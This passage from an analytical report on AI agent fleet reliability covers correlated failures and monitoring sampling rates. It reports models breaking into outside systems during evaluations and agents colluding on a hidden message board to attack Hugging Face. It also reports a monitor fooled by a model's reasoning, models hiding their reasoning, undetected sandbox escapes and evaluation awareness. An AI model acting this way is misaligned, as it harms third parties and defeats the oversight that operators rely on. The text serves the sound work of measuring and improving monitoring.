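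|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 42 days | 0.016% | 3 |
| 100 | 8.8 | 11 years | 92% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 8.8 | 1,140 years | 99.9% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 8.8 | 114,000 years | 99.999% | 3,000 |

The standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of agents that fail together. A bank could probably reimburse nine customers a year whose agents had emptied their accounts, but 10,000 on the same day might overwhelm it. A failure budget covers only the average, so an operator also needs a limit on the size of a single event.

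The average number of failures stays the same only if each agent's own failure rate does. A shared cause can group failures that would have happened anyway into one day without changing those rates, but the rates rise when one agent's failure causes extra failures in others.

### Why a quiet record is weaker evidence

If agents fail separately, a year without failures would be strong evidence that the assumed rate was too high. It would be weak evidence if failures come in events that hit 10,000 agents at once, because even at the assumed rate, 99.9% of years would have no failures and there would be a 99.1% chance of a decade without any.

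The rule of three still works, but it limits the rate of events rather than the rate of individual failures. If the whole fleet ran for thirty years without a failure, the upper limit would be one event per decade. If each event made 10,000 agents fail, that limit would still allow an average of 1,000 failures a year.

Adding agents to a test may not help either. Some shared causes, such as a bad update or an outage at a supplier, occur at a rate that doesn't depend on how many agents are running. The 30-day test of 10,000 agents covers only one month of such causes. If nothing goes wrong, the upper bound on these events is three per 30 days, or one every ten days. Testing a million agents for the same month would give the same bound.

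A record with some failures can also mislead. Suppose 10% of the failures come from events that each hit 10,000 agents at once. The operator would see about eight separate failures a year, which looks like a steady, well-understood rate, but no sign of the larger events, which happen about once every 11,400 years.

### A million runs that count as 92,000

Tests have the same problem when developers run each scenario many times. An agent that fails one run of a scenario is more likely to fail the others, so each repeat adds less information than a run of a new scenario.

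Let m be the number of runs of each scenario, v the variance of a single run's result, and ρ the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. The variance of the number of failures in a scenario is the sum of m separate variances and m(m − 1) covariances of ρv each, which comes to mv × (1 + (m − 1)ρ). Independent runs would give mv. The ratio is called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

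Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative. With 100 runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so a million runs carry the information of about 92,000. This table spreads a million runs over different numbers of scenarios, always with a correlation of 0.1:

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs |
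|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 1.9 | 526,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10.9 | 92,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100.9 | 9,900 |

With 10,000 scenarios, repeating them could never provide more information than 100,000 independent runs. After a million runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 92,000 rather than 3 in a million. This is approximate because the design effect describes variance rather than the chance of seeing no failures.

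A correlation as small as 0.1 can describe an agent that is perfectly safe in almost every scenario. Suppose one scenario in 10,000 is dangerous, and the agent fails in 10% of its runs there and never fails elsewhere. The correlation between runs is then almost exactly 0.1, because when dangerous scenarios are rare, ρ is close to the failure probability within them. The average failure rate is 1 in 100,000. A million independent runs at that rate would have only a 1 in 22,000 chance of producing no failures. But a test with 10,000 scenarios has a 37% chance of including no dangerous ones, and it will then show no failures however many times the developer repeats it.

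### Six runs out of 141,006

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems. Anthropic counts these as three incidents because four of the six were runs of one scenario and affected the same organisation.

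In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, a single run from January 2026. It was not among the 141,006 runs covered by the July review, which had missed transcripts from some other runs with internet access. This brings the total to seven runs in four incidents, with six of those runs among the 141,006. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of training and testing. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

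| Count | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 runs | 141,006 evaluation runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| 3 incidents | 141,006 evaluation runs | 1 in 47,000 |
| 7 runs | About 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million |

The highest of these rates is about 2,900 times the lowest. Both denominators are valid, but in most of the 481 million transcripts the model probably had little opportunity to do anything similar.

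The number of independent events is also unclear. The same outside partner built all the evaluations involved, and in each one a configuration error left internet access open although the prompt stated that Claude had none. The 95% range for the expected number is 2.2 to 13 if the six runs in the original review were independent, 0.6 to 8.8 if they count as three events, and 0.03 to 5.6 if the shared error makes them a single event. In the last case, the data hardly constrain the rate.

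Anthropic later rebuilt parts of the incidents as simulated tests. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. If dangerous scenarios are rare but agents fail in 80% of the runs that use them, the correlation between runs of the same scenario is about 0.8. A million runs spread over 10,000 scenarios would then provide only as much information as about 12,500 independent runs.

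None of these figures gives a failure rate for ordinary use. The models were told to break into a system, and they ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that the released versions have. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that such evaluations reward persistence in getting around obstacles and that developers run them many thousands of times. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely when nobody has told Claude to conduct a cyberattack, which is plausible but not a measured result.

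A rate per run is also hard to convert into a rate per agent-hour. The runs in the four incidents each included roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so they were closer to always-on operation than a typical short test is. If most of the other runs were much shorter, dividing by the number of runs would understate the risk of a long run.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Anthropic's incidents each involved agents working alone. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had made contact through an unsanctioned message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files.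 About 700 joined the attack.

| Group | Agents | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents launched | Tens of thousands | At most about 3.5% |
| Agents in contact on the board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Agents active on the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% |

If each of those 533 agents had independently had a 3.5% chance of joining, about 19 would have joined, but more than 480 did. However, besides having contact with the others, these agents differed from the rest in their tasks. The agents that looked for a way to cheat, and so found the board, usually had tasks that were impossible to complete. The impossible tasks were also a shared cause, and these counts cannot separate their effect from that of contact.

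The 700 agents all joined the same attack, so they provide little more information than a single agent would about how often such attacks begin. The counts also come from an evaluation that assigned the agents hacking work, and the main model involved was an unusually persistent internal one. METR looked mostly at one week of activity. The agreed scope excluded earlier message boards in training and the question of whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. An operator of email assistants therefore can't take 3.5%, 58% or 90% as a failure rate.

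The incident does show how contact can raise the average number of failures as well as the spread. Suppose each agent that fails leads R others to fail, on average. One initial failure then leads to R more, those lead to R², and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

With R at 0.5, each initial failure becomes two. With R at 0.9, it becomes ten, so a fleet that would have 8.8 failures a year with isolated agents would have 88. If R is 1 or more, a chain of failures can keep growing until someone stops it or it runs out of agents to reach. Tests that run each agent alone measure only the initial failures, so they miss this multiplication.

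### Programs that share mistakes

Engineers usually compensate for unreliable parts with redundancy. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. The expected gain is very large if the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

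Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether radar reflections came from an incoming threat. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. The programs were individually very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, more than one program would have failed on only about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

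About half of the faults involved more than one program, and all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared in programs from both universities. They blamed the difficulty of the problem rather than ambiguity in the specification. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

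*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 that would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake of calculating the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

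Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. Ron and colleagues call this strong evidence that the technique is useful, and a threefold reduction is worth having when agents can write extra programs with little effort. But if the programs had failed independently, the average for three would have been below 0.5. More than half of the single-program average also came from one program that failed 10,469 times, which two better programs could outvote. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because two programs that make the same mistake can outvote a correct one.

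Other results are more favourable to redundancy. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* tested 20 programs and found that fewer than 12% of 61 faults showed any positive correlation. Most of the shared faults were trivial enough for proper testing to catch. Still, shared faults affected as many as 14 components. Knight and Leveson concluded only that calculations based on independence overstate how much redundancy helps, and they cautioned that they had tested a single problem.

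It is extremely difficult to show that two versions fail independently. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) gives an example with three programs that each fail once per 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two of the programs would fail together about three times per 10 billion hours. If they instead failed together once per 10 million hours, testers could run the system for 100 years and still have a 92% chance of never seeing it happen. They could then wrongly conclude that the system was over 300 times more reliable than it is.

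### Mixing models and staggering updates

An operator can still reduce dependence by making agents less alike. Suppose the million-agent fleet uses four models instead of one, each in a quarter of the agents, with no faults in common. If each model's fault triggers as often as the single model's did, an event hits 2,500 agents every 285 years instead of 10,000 every 1,140 years. The average stays at 8.8 failures a year, but the standard deviation falls by half.

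This is a clear improvement if the main danger is that too many agents fail at once. It is worse if a single failure would be intolerable, because the chance of at least one event in any year is four times as high. The average also rises if the extra models are less reliable than the best one.

Different models are unlikely to fail completely independently, since they learn from much of the same text. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, using different coding tools made identical failures only slightly less common. Among pairs of programs in which both failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same tool failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different tools.

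A safeguard also needs information that does not come from the agent it checks. When Anthropic tested a new kind of monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor missed it because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the target was only a simulation. A monitor built on an unrelated model could make the same mistake if it relied on the same reasoning.

Staggering updates gives the operator time to intervene. Suppose a bad update makes 1% of agents fail within a day of installing it. If all 1 million agents in a fleet install it at once, 10,000 fail. If 10,000 agents install it first and the rest wait a day, about 100 fail, and the operator can cancel the update for the others. This reduces the average number of failures as well as the size of the event, but only if the operator notices the first failures in time.

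The case for staggering updates is based more on engineering judgement than on data. Shorthill and colleagues argue that differences in maintenance and operating conditions can cause only some copies of a program to fail together, but they developed their method because data on shared software failures are so scarce. Staggering also doesn't protect against a planted web page that affects both old and new versions, or a fault that appears only after agents have accumulated months of stored memory. When an update fixes a security hole, delaying it leaves most of the fleet open to attack for longer.

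## How much agent activity to monitor

Staggering updates protects a fleet only if the operator notices the first failures. To catch them, most operators rely on a monitor, usually another language model that reads records of what the agents did, and on people who check what the monitor flags. The sampling rate is the fraction of agent activity that a monitor or a person reviews. Sensitivity is the probability that a monitor or a person recognises a failure when reviewing it.

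How much activity an operator needs to review depends on the purpose. A sample of a few per cent is often enough to estimate the failure rate or notice when it rises, but stopping a single failure before it does harm requires reviewing almost everything.

### The chance of seeing a failure

Suppose an operator reviews a random fraction f of all activity with sensitivity s. It sees any given failure with probability fs and misses it with probability 1 − fs. It misses all of k separate failures with probability (1 − fs)ᵏ, so the chance of seeing at least one is

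1 − (1 − fs)ᵏ

If a monitor reviews a fraction f of agent activity and detects each failure in that activity with probability s, it will catch an average of kfs out of k failures. After the failure-free 30-day test of 10,000 agents, the million-agent fleet could still have up to 3,650 catastrophic failures a year. Reviewing 0.1% of the fleet's activity with perfect sensitivity would catch about 3.7 of those on average. If the fleet had only one failure that year, the same review would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching it.

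| Share of activity reviewed | At least one of 3,650 failures | At least one of 876 | At least one of 9 | A single failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 58% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 1% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 8.6% | 1% |
| 10% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 61% | 10% |
| 50% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 99.8% | 50% |

Halving the monitor's sensitivity has the same effect in the formula as halving the sampling rate, but the two differ in practice. A random sample will eventually include every kind of failure, while a monitor may miss the same kind every time, however many records it reads.

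### Estimating the failure rate

Suppose the fleet runs for T agent-hours and reviewers check a fraction f of that activity with sensitivity s, the share of failures they catch. If they find x failures, the estimated failure rate is x/(fsT). For example, if they review 0.1% of a year's activity with perfect sensitivity and find four failures, the estimate is 4,000 failures in the whole fleet, with a 95% range of about 1,100 to 10,200. Measuring a rate to within 20% takes about 96 observed failures, as it did for self-driving cars. If the fleet has 3,650 failures a year, the operator would have to review 2.6% of the year's activity to observe that many, or 3.7% if the monitor's sensitivity were 72%.

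If reviewers find nothing, the rule of three applies only to the failures they would have recognised:

95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / (s × agent-hours reviewed)

The table gives the amount of agent activity reviewers would need to check to show that the failure rate is below one per 10 million agent-hours, or 876 failures a year across the fleet.

| Sensitivity | Agent-hours to review without finding a failure | Time at a 1% sampling rate |
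|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 million | 125 days |
| 72% | 42 million | 174 days |
| 50% | 60 million | 250 days |
| 10% | 300 million | 3.4 years |

A monitor's sensitivity is itself an estimate. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a monitor on cases of cheating that people had identified by hand, to estimate how often it missed one. AISI still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

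An operator can include this uncertainty in the calculation. Suppose testers stage 100 failures and the monitor catches 72. The true sensitivity could be as low as 62%. To keep 95% confidence overall, the operator can split the 5% chance of error equally between the sensitivity and the failure count, which raises the 3 in the formula to 3.7. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3.7/0.62, or about 6, divided by the agent-hours reviewed, which is twice the bound for a perfect monitor.

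### Noticing that the rate has risen

The operator sees each failure with probability fs, the sampling rate times the sensitivity, so an average of 1/(fs) failures happen up to and including the first one the operator sees. This number does not depend on the failure rate or the size of the fleet. At a 0.1% sampling rate and perfect sensitivity, it is 1,000 failures, which takes 100 days in a fleet that has ten failures a day and 114 years in one that has 8.8 a year.

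Lesser failures are common enough for the operator to detect a change much sooner. Suppose the fleet normally has one lesser failure per 100,000 agent-hours, or 1,680 a week. An operator who reviews 0.1% of activity will see an average of 1.7 a week. The operator investigates whenever a week's count reaches six, which happens by chance about once in two and a half years. If the failure rate doubles, the average count rises to 3.4, and it takes about eight weeks for a weekly count to reach six. If the rate rises tenfold, the count will almost certainly reach six in the first full week.

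At a 1% sampling rate, the normal weekly count is about 17. A threshold of 28 gives false signals equally rarely, and the operator notices a doubling in just over a week.

Monitoring a small sample of activity is also surprisingly effective at limiting the damage from a fault that many agents share. Suppose a bad update makes 10,000 agents fail at a steady pace over 24 hours. The monitor catches 72% of the failures in the activity it checks, and the operator halts the fleet 30 minutes after the monitor flags the first one.

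| Share of activity reviewed | Average failures until the monitor flags one | Failures before the fleet stops | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.4 | 210 | 98% |
| 1% | 139 | 350 | 97% |
| 0.1% | 1,400 | 1,600 | 84% |

Reviewing a hundred times as much activity prevents only about another 1% of the failures, because most of the remaining harm happens during the half-hour response. But this operator halts a million agents after a single alarm, which is realistic only if false alarms are very rare.

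### False alarms

The million-agent fleet produces 24 million agent-hours a day. If the monitor reads everything and raises one false alarm per 100,000 agent-hours, the operator gets 240 false alarms a day, or 87,600 a year.

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real. If r is the failure rate and a is the rate of false alarms, both per agent-hour, then real alarms arrive at a rate of rs and the share of alarms that are real is

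rs / (rs + a)

With perfect sensitivity, the fleet's alarms would divide up like this:

| True failure rate | Real alarms a year | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 per 10 million agent-hours | 3,650 | 87,600 | 1 in 25 |
| 1 per 10 million | 876 | 87,600 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 per billion | 8.8 | 87,600 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1.1 per 100 billion | 0.1 | 87,600 | 1 in 880,000 |

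As agents become safer, each alarm is less likely to be real. The workload is still manageable, since 15 people on eight-hour shifts can check 240 alarms a day if each takes half an hour. Keeping reviewers attentive is harder. At one failure per billion agent-hours, each reviewer would work for nearly three years between real alarms and dismiss about 10,000 false ones in that time. If reviewers wrongly dismiss one real alarm in ten, the rate HSE assumes for plant operators, a monitor with 72% sensitivity and its reviewers would together catch only 65% of failures.

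One false alarm per 100,000 agent-hours is also a demanding standard, because at 100 actions an hour it allows only one mistaken flag per 10 million actions. A monitor that wrongly flagged one action in 100,000 would raise 24,000 false alarms a day and keep 1,500 people busy. The usual remedy is a second, more careful check on whatever the first one flags. If the second check dismisses 99% of the false alarms, their number falls back to 240 a day, but it might also dismiss 10% of the real ones. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers of this kind before any human response. The first layer, which uses the least compute, consists of probes that look for warning signs in the model's internal activity. The next three are a model that reviews the record, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation.

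*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) advises evaluators looking for a rare event, such as a coding agent deleting a database, to focus on avoiding misses, on the grounds that there will be so few cases that people can easily sort the real ones from the false ones by hand. That is sound advice for an evaluation with a few thousand runs, but in a fleet of a million agents, a monitor tuned to miss nothing could flag more cases than people can review.

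The operator could send alarms to the agents' owners instead of its own staff. With 240 false alarms a day in total, an owner would see one every 11 years on average, and with 24,000 a day, one every six weeks. Pausing an agent to ask its owner would therefore cause little disruption, although the owner may be asleep or may not understand the question.

### Reviewing the riskiest activity most

An hour of moving money deserves more attention than an hour of reading web pages. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from a non-profit coalition, proposes scaling monitoring to how much harm a failure could do, whether anyone could reverse it, and what the agent's design allows. Financial transfers, deletions and messages count as irreversible. Memory that persists across sessions and a free choice of tools both raise the need for monitoring, so always-on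 agents rank high on this last factor.

Suppose 1% of the fleet's agent-hours involve risky work of this kind and account for 90% of its 3,650 failures a year. The operator can afford to review about 1% of all agent-hours, with perfect sensitivity, and can divide that effort in several ways:

| Share of risky hours reviewed | Share of other hours reviewed | Chance of catching a given failure | Typical error in the estimated total |
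|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 17% |
| 23% | 0.8% | 21% | 7% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 45% | 8% |
| 100% | None | 90% | Unknown |

The second row gives the most accurate estimate of the total, because the error is smallest when the sampling rate is proportional to the square root of the failure rate. Failures here are about 890 times as common in risky hours as in others, so the operator should review about 30 times as large a share of the risky hours. Reviewing only risky hours would catch the most failures, but the operator would learn nothing about the rest. The third row is a sensible compromise for an operator that wants both to estimate the total and to catch failures.

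When sampling is unequal, each failure that reviewers find has to count as 1/(fs) failures, using the sampling rate and sensitivity for that kind of activity. In the third row, reviewers would find about 1,640 failures in risky hours and two in ordinary hours. Without the correction, ordinary hours would seem to account for 0.1% of failures. With it, each failure found in risky hours counts as two and each one found in ordinary hours counts as 200, so ordinary hours account for roughly 400 failures, or about 11% of the total. The estimate of 400 is rough, since one more or one fewer discovery would change it by 200.

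Anthropic found that about 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, so a monitor that checked only those calls would have far fewer to review. For each one, though, it would also have to read enough of the preceding record to understand the call.

### Keeping runs whole

Random sampling works badly if the operator samples individual actions. Suppose the operator can recognise a failure only by seeing three actions together, as in the earlier example of a password that leaks through an agent's notes. If the operator reviews 1% of actions at random, it has a one-in-a-million chance of seeing all three. If it instead reviews 1% of runs from beginning to end, the chance is 1%, ten thousand times higher, for the same amount of reading.

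Kirgis and colleagues similarly argue that evaluation records must not leave out significant parts of what an agent did, especially if a language model is judging the record. They also argue that nobody can tell whether an agent cheated without seeing all its instructions. OpenAI added monitoring of whole runs after its long-running internal model misbehaved.

An always-on agent never finishes its run, so the operator has to choose how long to follow it. It could pick 10,000 agents at random, follow each for a month along with any subagents, then pick another 10,000. A one-month window would cut off about 13% of four-day failures partway through, unless reviewers could look back at older records. But each extra hour with the same agent adds less information than an hour with a new one, just as rerunning a test scenario adds less than running a new one. An operator that mainly wants to know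 the failure rate should therefore follow many agents for a short time, and one that worries about slow failures should follow fewer for longer.

### Five months of monitoring at OpenAI

OpenAI has published some of the few real figures on monitoring at scale. In March 2026, it described a system that watches the coding agents its staff use (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). A monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the whole session, including the agent's written reasoning and tool calls, within 30 minutes of the session's end. It rates the severity of each suspicious case and sends the case to people.

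The monitor covered more than 99.9% of the traffic and read tens of millions of runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest alert level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming, meaning the deliberate pursuit of hidden goals.

How informative the zero is depends on the monitor's sensitivity to scheming. OpenAI said it could not yet measure with confidence how often the monitor misses misbehaviour in real traffic. The table assumes 20 million runs. Its last column also assumes that each run lasted an hour and applies the result to the million-agent fleet.

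| Sensitivity | Upper bound on cases in 20 million runs | Upper bound per run | Cases a year in the fleet at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 1.5 in 10 million | 1,300 |
| 72% | 4.2 | 2.1 in 10 million | 1,800 |
| 50% | 6 | 3 in 10 million | 2,600 |
| 10% | 30 | 1.5 in a million | 13,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 1.5 in 100,000 | 130,000 |

Even with a perfect monitor, the five months of monitoring would be weak evidence about a fleet of this size, because a million agents accumulate 20 million agent-hours in 20 hours. The figures are still evidence against frequent scheming among the coding agents of that time, unless the monitor missed nearly all of it.

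There is some evidence that it was not. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others that nobody had reported. If there had been 20 such reports, its sensitivity to that kind of behaviour would be at least 86%. But behaviour that employees notice is probably also easy for a monitor to detect. OpenAI's monitor also scored perfectly in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code, though the company said the test was easier than real use in several respects.

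The unmonitored 0.1% came mostly from custom or local set-ups. If those unmonitored runs were 1,000 times as likely to go wrong as monitored ones, they would produce about half of all failures. Coverage also depends on what counts as agent activity. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) examined the system as it stood in July. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports the resulting estimates: 99.2% of traffic from the company's coding agent was eligible for monitoring, but only about 75% to 94% of a wider category of internal agent traffic, with substantial uncertainty.

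### Models that are harder to monitor

A monitor's sensitivity can vary because it depends partly on how much the agent's behaviour reveals. In December 2026, AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported, based on pre-release tests of frontier models, that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch an agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

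One of those properties is that models write out their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over very long texts.

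AISI also told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor's sensitivity to Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts was therefore at most 55%.

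This result doesn't estimate the risk in ordinary use, because the model was a pre-release version without its safeguards and was following instructions. It refused in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly against behaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

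OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent, although it relies on two indirect measures that it calls imperfect. This matters for interpreting the March figures because the monitor used for them read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions.

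A drop in the monitor's sensitivity can hide a rise in the failure rate. If failures double while sensitivity drops from 90% to 45%, the number of alarms stays the same, and an operator who watches only the alarms won't notice the change. The operator therefore has to measure sensitivity again for every new model. About 310 staged failures are enough to measure a sensitivity of around 72% to within five percentage points.

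But staged failures may not be representative. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood, so an operator should treat a measured sensitivity as provisional even when the sample is large.

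### Stopping a failure in time

To prevent a catastrophe, a monitor has to catch the failure while someone can still stop it:

share of failures stopped = sampling rate × sensitivity × share still preventable when someone acts

Suppose a monitor covers 99.9% of agent activity and detects 72% of the failures in it, but by the time anyone responds, it is too late to prevent nine in ten of those. The monitor then stops about 7% of all failures. Raising coverage to 100% would barely change that figure. Checking each action before the agent takes it would raise it to 72%.

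A review that starts when a session ends is especially unsuitable for an always-on agent, whose session may never end. Even in a ten-hour session, a mistake made in the first hour goes unread for at least nine hours. Tarre notes that a faster version of OpenAI's system could eventually check actions before they happen.

The failure budget makes the requirement stricter still. If the agents make 87,600 catastrophic attempts a year, as in the earlier example with two safeguards, a monitor with 99.9% coverage leaves about 88 of them unread. A budget of one catastrophe per decade allows only 0.1 a year. Making the monitor more sensitive doesn't help, because it still wouldn't read those 88 attempts. A better design prevents the agent from taking an irreversible action until a check has approved it. Every irreversible action is then checked, and if the monitor breaks down, the agent has to wait.

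### The price of full coverage

Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, which are already expensive. Kirgis and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that looking for one behaviour in a finished record is much easier than doing the work, and that the judge has to read the record only a few times.

Both can be right, because the amount of compute a monitor needs depends on when it reads. A monitor that rereads the whole history before each of 1,000 steps reads about 500 times as much text as one that reads the finished record once, unless it can reuse its earlier work. Checking every action in advance therefore takes a lot of compute, but checking only the irreversible ones may be practical. The monitor can read everything else later, in one pass.

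Privacy is a harder constraint for personal agents than for OpenAI's coding agents, because Dots and Muse have access to their owners' emails and logins. OpenAI limits human access to its staff's sessions by showing people only the cases that the monitor flags. Under the same rule, with 240 false alarms a day, a stranger would still read part of an owner's private record 87,600 times a year, affecting about one owner in 12. Kirgis and colleagues suggest anonymisation and controlled access for evaluation records. Both would help here, but it is difficult to anonymise an inbox without removing the details that show whether an email went to the wrong person.

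To discover what the monitor misses, people also have to read some records it did not flag. Following a random 0.1% of the fleet would expose the records of 1,000 owners at a time. The operator could ask for volunteers, but they may give their agents less sensitive work than other owners do.
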